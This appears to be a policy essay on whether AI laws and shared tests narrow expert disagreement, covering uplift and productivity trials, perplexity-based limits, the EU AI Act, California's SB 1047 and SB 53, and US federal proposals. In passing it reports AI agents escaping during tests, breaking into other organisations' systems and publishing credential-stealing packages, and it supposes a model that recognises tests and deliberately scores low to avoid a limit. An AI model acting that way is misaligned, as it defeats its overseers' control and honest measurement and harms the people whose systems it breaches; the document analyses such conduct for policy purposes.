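The researchers had announced in advance that their main measure would be whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant, and it also got further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

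So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30 percent chance of showing a statistically significant difference. The pooled analysis is more sensitive, but Hong and colleagues chose it after seeing how few participants had succeeded.

The trial does narrow what experts can reasonably claim. They cannot easily argue that AI models from mid-2025 could turn an ordinary student into a competent virologist in eight weeks, or that the models gave no help with the early steps. Optimists and pessimists can still disagree about people with more training and about later models. The models tested were more than six months old when the results came out in February 2026. A law could require developers to fund the same trial for each new generation of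 models, and both sides would find a rising completion rate hard to dismiss. But the trial alone takes eight weeks, so the results might always describe models that people had stopped using.

### Productivity and jobs

Tests of AI's benefits also have trouble keeping up. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. The trial is strong evidence against relying on users' impressions, as much of the argument about AI's benefits had done.

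METR started a larger trial that August. Programmers from the original group now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new participants took 4 percent less, but the margins of error included no effect. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains why the measure had become harder to interpret. Many programmers left out tasks they did not want to do without AI, which were probably the tasks where it helped most. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how long they had spent on each task. As AI became more useful, people became less willing to work without it, and METR lost a fair comparison, much as the 1962 drug amendments had left researchers without a comparison group.

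Economists studying AI and jobs cannot randomly assign AI to whole occupations, and their results conflict. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no drop in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs that AI barely affects, which suggests some other cause.

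These findings may conflict less than they seem to. They come from different countries and measure different things, and a company that stops hiring young people can take years to shrink noticeably. Economists could narrow the dispute by agreeing in advance on a comparison, such as young workers in exposed and unexposed jobs at the same company.

### What changed minds in 2026

If shared tests narrow disagreement, some experts should be able to name a result that changed their minds, and Cotra can. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR had measured a time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra decided that the forecast had been much too conservative. The same measure has also counted against expectations of very fast progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and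 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen fairly good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by that August, but found that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, made a larger revision. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. An important reason was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, because researchers can try many ideas and measure which ones work.

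Patel also cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, which concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the assessment persuaded many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Patel's reasons concern AI's capabilities rather than regulation. Because Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, these changes of mind show that test results can change opinions, but not that a binding rule is needed. A rule might have made more of the evidence public.

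Ege Erdil, a researcher, still expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed much more than Patel had expected, and both thought the situation was serious enough to need a plan, whichever of them was right. They disagreed on two questions that time-horizon tests cannot answer: how well far more capable AI systems would treat people, and how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice.

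Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September. Such results give people with different views a good reason to revise their forecasts in the same direction, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the resulting systems will be dangerous.

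### When a limit depends on the measure

For now, companies usually benefit when their models score well on tests of ability, but that could change if a high score required them to stop. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

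OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually appear the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is 4, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

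The measure is more precise than time horizons and cheaper, because nobody has to pay specialists to spend a week on each task. It can also show rapid progress. After OpenAI published its record on a related measure, the logarithm of perplexity, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this logarithm had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

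Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Such training can make an agent much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

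Suppose the limit forbids models with a perplexity below 4. Larch, the imaginary AI company, stops ordinary training at 4.1, then uses reinforcement learning until its agent can complete 40-hour tasks. A competitor's model has a perplexity of 3.9 but can complete only 10-hour tasks. The rule would allow Larch's model and forbid the weaker one. Perplexity might have been a good guide to capability before the limit existed, but it stopped being one because Larch changed how it trained its models. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people have a reason to aim at it.

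Volkswagen cheated on official emissions tests by selling about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised the tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, and the European Union later added road tests to its rules. An AI developer might not need to write such software, because a model that recognises tests could learn to do badly on those where a high score triggers a limit.

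A measure is harder to game when it is close to what people care about. Drug companies have had a strong reason to manipulate controlled trials since 1962, and some have, but it is hard to make patients recover with a drug that does not work. For AI, the closest equivalents are probably records of what agents do in ordinary use, including how often they exceed their instructions and whether anyone stops them. A regulator could combine these records with several tests of ability and keep some of the tasks secret. This would make the rule harder to evade but also harder for outsiders to check, and a company that failed a secret test could reasonably complain.

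OpenAI and Anthropic have at least begun comparing perplexity figures and arguing about the measure's faults before any regulatory limit depends on it. Once a limit does, each company will know which measure favours its own models, and honest objections will be much harder to tell from self-interested ones.

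## What AI laws have done to the dispute so far

Lawmakers in Europe and California have already had to choose how to measure AI, and both chose the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's law sets the threshold at 10^26. These thresholds are easier to apply than a time horizon, but they will become less useful as developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computation.

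Laws like these are weak natural experiments. Researchers can learn from them although nobody designed them as research, but AI was changing quickly at the same time, and no group of experts was unaffected by the laws and could serve as a comparison. Researchers can still examine what each law makes companies reveal, who may see it, and whether any expert has cited it as a reason to change their mind.

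One participant in the 2023 adversarial collaboration lowered their risk estimate because they expected binding AI laws, but no such law had yet produced evidence for them to learn from.

### What Europe makes developers reveal

According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted over nine months with comments from companies and campaign groups. Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups.

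Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duties it covers are binding. Regulators presume that companies following the Code comply with the law, while other companies have to prove compliance some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025).

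The safety chapter requires information that would interest both optimists and pessimists. According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must divide each major risk into levels and describe the safeguards each level would need. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, and justify the estimate. LEAP asks its panellists for similar dated forecasts, but signatories can base theirs on models that nobody else has seen.

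Outside experts will probably not read these forecasts in full. Companies send them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and the Office must protect confidential information. The Code asks companies to publish summaries only if necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and lets them leave out commercially sensitive material. The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, but this is more useful for finding pirated books than for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

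### Which incidents companies must report

The duty to report incidents should be the Act's best source of new evidence, but it depends on the definition of a "serious incident". An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, published by the legal research institute LawAI, explains why this definition fits AI models badly. Legislators wrote it for products with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

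The break-in at Hugging Face plausibly meets only the last of these criteria, and only if "property" includes computer systems as well as physical objects. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches also count, but the guidelines are not binding. It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the break-in was never meant for release. The Act applies more clearly to a second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it went on public sale during the incident.

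OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suspects that uncertainty about the definition is partly responsible.

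OpenAI also told the public about Hugging Face, and METR published its investigation, so Kapoor and Narayanan could revise their views that summer without seeing what OpenAI had sent to Brussels. The duty to tell the regulator may have made OpenAI more willing to tell the public, but only people inside the company would know. The RubyGems case shows that even when a developer is subject to a reporting law, the regulator may have to find out some other way.

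### Sixty experts and three readers

The Act does give some independent experts a route to confidential evidence. In June 2026 the European Commission announced a 60-member Scientific Panel (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel advises the AI Office, helps it choose evaluation methods, and can formally alert it to a systemic risk if a majority of its members agree.

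*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how panel members can obtain information from a company. The member leading a task makes the request, with the support of at least a third of the panel. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, only the lead member and those assigned to help, normally two others, may read the reply. A request may therefore need the support of twenty experts, of whom only three will see the answer. All members have signed a declaration of confidentiality. The panel publishes its opinions, but leaves out trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything that would harm the EU's strategic interests.

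Suppose these rules applied to Larch, the imaginary AI company, and three panel members learned that 40 of its 200 agents had escaped in an unpublished test. They could recommend that the AI Office act, and the other 57 members might accept their judgement. An optimist outside the panel would see only the recommendation, not the test results. This may be a sensible way to protect security and trade secrets, but outsiders would have to trust the three members, and the argument that regulation narrows disagreement depends on people seeing the evidence for themselves.

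Some optimists may also distrust the panel's membership. The European Commission's list includes Bengio, Charlotte Stix, who proposed incompletely theorized agreements for AI, and Hjalmar Wijk, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI. It does not include LeCun, Narayanan or Kapoor. The eligibility rules provide innocent reasons for this. Members cannot work for a company that provides AI systems, which probably rules out LeCun, and at least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of their closest trading partners. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss of control, the monitoring of models, and AI that improves itself. Optimists would give more weight to an opinion on those subjects if one of them had helped write it.

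### The first inquiries

The Commission could not punish developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information and access to a model, order safeguards, restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Refusing an information request is itself an offence, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission still prefers to begin with private discussions with developers, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues".

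The AI Office has few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that it had 145 staff, 38 of them in its safety team. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for a safety team of 100.

In October the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked them to the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests, an Anthropic model had broken into the systems of three other organisations. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the two companies had earlier volunteered some documents, but the AI Office found them inadequate. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation, and how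 companies monitor the use of their models.

This sequence gives some support to the claim that companies reveal more when the law requires it. Both companies were free to withhold the first set of documents but could have faced fines for withholding the second. However, nobody outside the companies and the Commission knows whether the replies contained anything important, so the replies cannot yet have brought outside experts closer to agreement.

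On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. LawAI replies that the Act requires developers to test their models this way. The disagreement resembles the one over MON810 maize, in which governments had to express every objection as a claim about safety. Companies and officials may spend months arguing about the meaning of "research" instead of the more useful question of why the agents escaped.

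### The standards that are not ready

Another part of the AI Act covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that helps choose job applicants or assess borrowers. Companies are supposed to show that they comply by following technical "harmonised standards", which the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write in 2023. The drafts fell well behind schedule. In 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until the standards were ready, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery. These rules have therefore produced almost no evidence about AI's everyday harms and benefits.

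People also disagree about who should write the standards. A joint committee of two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, does most of this work. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found that more than half of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies. Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned in 2021 that such bodies would make decisions about people's rights with little involvement from those affected.

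The companies' defenders can answer that engineers know what a test can measure, which was the reason for putting industry experts on the ozone treaty's technology panel. That is a good reason to let engineers judge the accuracy of a hiring program, but a poor reason to let them decide how much unfairness to job applicants is acceptable, since they have no special knowledge of that. Who objects to the rules also seems to depend on who writes them. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice, and in this case a company, Meta, complained about the result.

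### SB 1047

California's first attempt at a law on catastrophic risk, SB 1047, publicly divided AI researchers more than any earlier bill. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths. The state could have sued developers who failed to comply.

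Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. In August 2024, together with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, they wrote to California's leaders that it was the bare minimum for regulating the technology effectively. Bengio argued that companies should not be left to assess themselves.

Three other prominent researchers opposed the bill, for different reasons:

- LeCun thought that the existential risk behind it was an illusion, and that governments should regulate uses of AI, not research and development.
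- Andrew Ng, who helped to found Google Brain, agreed about regulating uses. He compared the bill to making the manufacturer of an electric motor liable for anything harmful that somebody builds with it.
- Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who created an image collection that was crucial to deep learning, feared for universities and open-source software. Developers could not shut down a model once others had downloaded it, she argued, and might stop sharing models if they were liable for what strangers did with them.

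LeCun's position rested partly on a factual claim, so evidence about the danger might have changed it. Such evidence would have done much less to answer Ng and Li, who objected mainly to where the bill placed responsibility. Li had founded an AI company with money from Andreessen's investment firm, which campaigned against the bill. Supporters sometimes mentioned this, but her objection about downloaded models was sound enough that legislators changed the text to limit the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

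Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He called for more empirical evidence and objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He said this could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a group of experts on AI policy. The group's final report, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues prepared, appeared in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, amended a new bill, SB 53, to follow much of the report's advice on transparency and incident reporting. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

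| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Duty to take reasonable care against disasters | Yes | No |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
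| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, more for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 had a much calmer reception than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it, and Meta called it a step in the right direction. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised SB 1047 and later advised the White House, praised SB 53's drafters for their technical realism and restraint.

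SB 53's lighter requirements, the expert group and new evidence could each explain the change. SB 53 dropped the duties that had most worried Li and Ng. Through the expert group, one of SB 1047's best-known critics took a leading part in designing the alternative. According to the group's final report, evidence of danger from advanced models, including help with weapons, had grown since the veto.

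New York provides a rough comparison. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which originally resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53 because it required companies to take appropriate safeguards against disasters. Legislators and critics had the same new evidence about AI as the Californians did, but they repeated many of the objections to SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. New evidence alone was not enough to calm the critics. But we can't tell from this comparison whether SB 53's smaller demands or the expert group made the difference in California, because New York's original bill had neither.

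The experts still disagreed about AI, despite the calmer reception of SB 53. Li had said in 2024 that she supported regulation in principle, so she could help design a transparency law without changing her mind. LeCun and Hinton disagreed as much as ever. SB 53 is better evidence that experts can settle on a law than that their disagreement about AI has narrowed.

### What SB 53 has revealed

Anyone can read the safety plans that SB 53 requires and compare them across companies. Most of the largest developers had already published such plans voluntarily, but they can no longer withdraw or ignore them without breaking the law. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks.

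The incident reports are much less useful to experts. LawAI explains that California's emergency services office receives them and may share them with certain officials but not with other developers. The public gets only a yearly summary that combines all the reports. Each report has to include little more than a date, a reason and a short description, and the state has no specific power to order an investigation.

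Most of the law's categories also require that someone has been hurt. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If Larch's agents escaped and broke into a competitor's computers without injuring anyone, Larch would often not have to report it. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A pessimist would probably think Larch's escape met this test, and an optimist would probably think it didn't, so the state would get the least information about the incidents that experts dispute most.

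LawAI also found that companies have an incentive to know less about the risks of their models, a problem that earlier information rules have had to overcome. Large developers must assess the risks from models they use internally and send the state summaries. But the law sets no standard for how thorough these assessments must be, so a developer can limit what the state learns by looking less carefully. After the Hugging Face incident, Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes to the definition of a reportable incident. LawAI wants the definition to cover observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed.

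### Why believers in regulation oppose the bill

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, law professor Peter Salib (2025) discusses three critics of state AI bills who accepted that AI might soon cause disasters and that targeted laws were necessary. Ball and the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein criticised SB 1047, while Kevin Frazier, also a legal scholar, opposed RAISE. They complained of vague terms, weak state enforcement, and penalties or burdens that fell on the wrong companies, and they preferred a single federal law.

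The critics accepted that the problem was real, so this differs from solution aversion. It is closer to the weaker kind of agreement Sunstein described, in which people share a principle but disagree about what it requires in a particular case.

Salib's answer is that the criticisms are often correct but would apply to almost any law. Every statute has some vague words, and every regulator has a limited budget. A critic also has to show that a better law is likely. A simple calculation makes the point. Suppose the bill on offer would remove a fraction v of the risk, and a better one would remove w. If passing the first bill would rule out the second, it makes sense to hold out only if the better bill's chance of passing, p, satisfies

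p > v/w

If the first bill would remove 10 percent of the risk and the better one 20 percent, holding out for the better one makes sense only if it has more than an even chance of passing. In June 2025 a federal safety law had a far lower chance than that, because the Trump administration openly opposed one. The case for holding out is even weaker if passing the first bill would not rule out the second.

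The calculation assumes that the first bill does no harm. Ball and Rozenshtein worried that one state's attitude to risk would bind companies throughout the country, and anyone who thinks that harm is large will put v near zero or below. So two people can agree about the size of the danger and still reach opposite conclusions about a bill. By December 2026, California and New York had laws on catastrophic risk and Congress had passed none, so events have mostly supported Salib.

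### The American arrangement of 2026

In 2026 the US government gained considerable control over the release of AI models without a new statute. In June President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it did not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally stop sensitive technology from going abroad, against Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic had to withdraw the models and could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. In early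 November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

This arrangement had more immediate force than anything in the EU or California, but it gave experts very little to study. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is seriously dangerous, and the government then suspends it without publishing any tests. The pessimist believes officials are four times as likely to suspend a dangerous model as a safe one, so the pessimist's estimate rises to 31 percent. The optimist believes the decision was political and equally likely whether the model was dangerous or safe, so the optimist's estimate stays at 10 percent. If officials had published the test results, the two could at least have argued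 about those.

The models' return after 19 days was no easier to interpret. Anthropic may have fixed a real fault, or the government may have concluded that there was no fault to fix. Regulation can therefore bind companies without giving experts any shared evidence, and secrecy can even deepen their disagreement. Officials may have good reasons to withhold details that would help attackers, but they could still disclose which dangers they tested for, what would have counted as a failure, and whether the models passed.

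### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for a permanent system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who would produce the evidence.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What the evidence would be for |
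|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Checking models against federal safety standards before the company uses or releases them |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Deciding whether to approve each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Judging risk without binding federal safety standards |

Under the SAFE AI Act, officials would test models before companies used them even internally, so they would see evidence that companies now keep to themselves. The government could also require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow. However, an optimist would probably not trust an alarming result from a government evaluator without seeing it, just as a pessimist would probably not trust a reassuring one from Larch. Most of the act's measures would begin only after 18 months, when the models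 that prompted it would be long out of date.

FRONTIER is the mildest of the three but might help outside experts more. The version introduced in July would have required model cards, which describe what a model can do and how its developer tested it. It also included risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Model cards are normally public, so researchers who disagreed about a model could work from the same document.

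The White House has told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor who is paid by the company and whose findings stay private would reassure few people who had doubts. All these proposals would help experts more if they required publication. For instance, the regulator could be required to release the method and overall result of every test within 90 days, unless it explains in writing what it has left out.

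### Campaign money and state laws

There is plenty of evidence that AI regulation has intensified the political fight. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend against politicians who favoured strict AI rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates on the other side. Hashim and colleagues expect spending in the 2028 election to be far greater than in the 2026 midterms.

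This fits the argument that rules attach burdens to findings and so give companies a reason to fight. It is weak evidence about whether experts' beliefs have moved apart, because a person can spend heavily against a state law and still think AI is dangerous. People at two leading AI companies have given money to opposite sides, but in November Brockman joined Altman in proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

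The most persistent fight has been over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. In 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. In June 2026 a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act proposed a narrower, three-year ban, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The proposed ban applied to state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

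The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) noted that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft. But their opposition was partly about who should make the rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, in remarks carried by ArcaMax, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but rejected it because it would override state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework on AI safety yet proposed, but thought that overriding state laws made it worse than nothing. Both opposed the bill but accepted much of it. None of the three proposals before Congress in December would override stronger state laws.

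### Who has come to accept rules

Several former opponents of regulation have moved towards it. Bullock describes a remarkable change among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to block state safety laws. They changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at cyberattacks, in April 2026. In September, after the summer's break-ins, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, presented this as a rare moment of agreement between the parties. But in October the White House was still showing little interest in the growing calls for regulation, according to Rao (2026) in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*.

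These are mostly politicians, and the timing suggests they were responding to what AI could do. Neither Mythos nor the break-in at Hugging Face became public because a law required it. Among the experts, Ball is a clearer case of a critic who came to accept a rule, but he did so because of how SB 53 was worded, not because he had changed his estimate of the danger.

Existing laws seem to have influenced what people are willing to agree on. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers of the most advanced models should adopt and publish safety plans, even though the federal government has fought the states over regulation. The Great American AI Act would have required such plans from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Once California had a working rule, its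 supporters and some of its former critics could copy the text without agreeing on why it was right.

That agreement may not extend to stronger measures. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, co-led the Great American AI Act and the July version of FRONTIER with Democrat Lori Trahan. He is not a formal sponsor of the revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in place, although Trahan says they are still talking.
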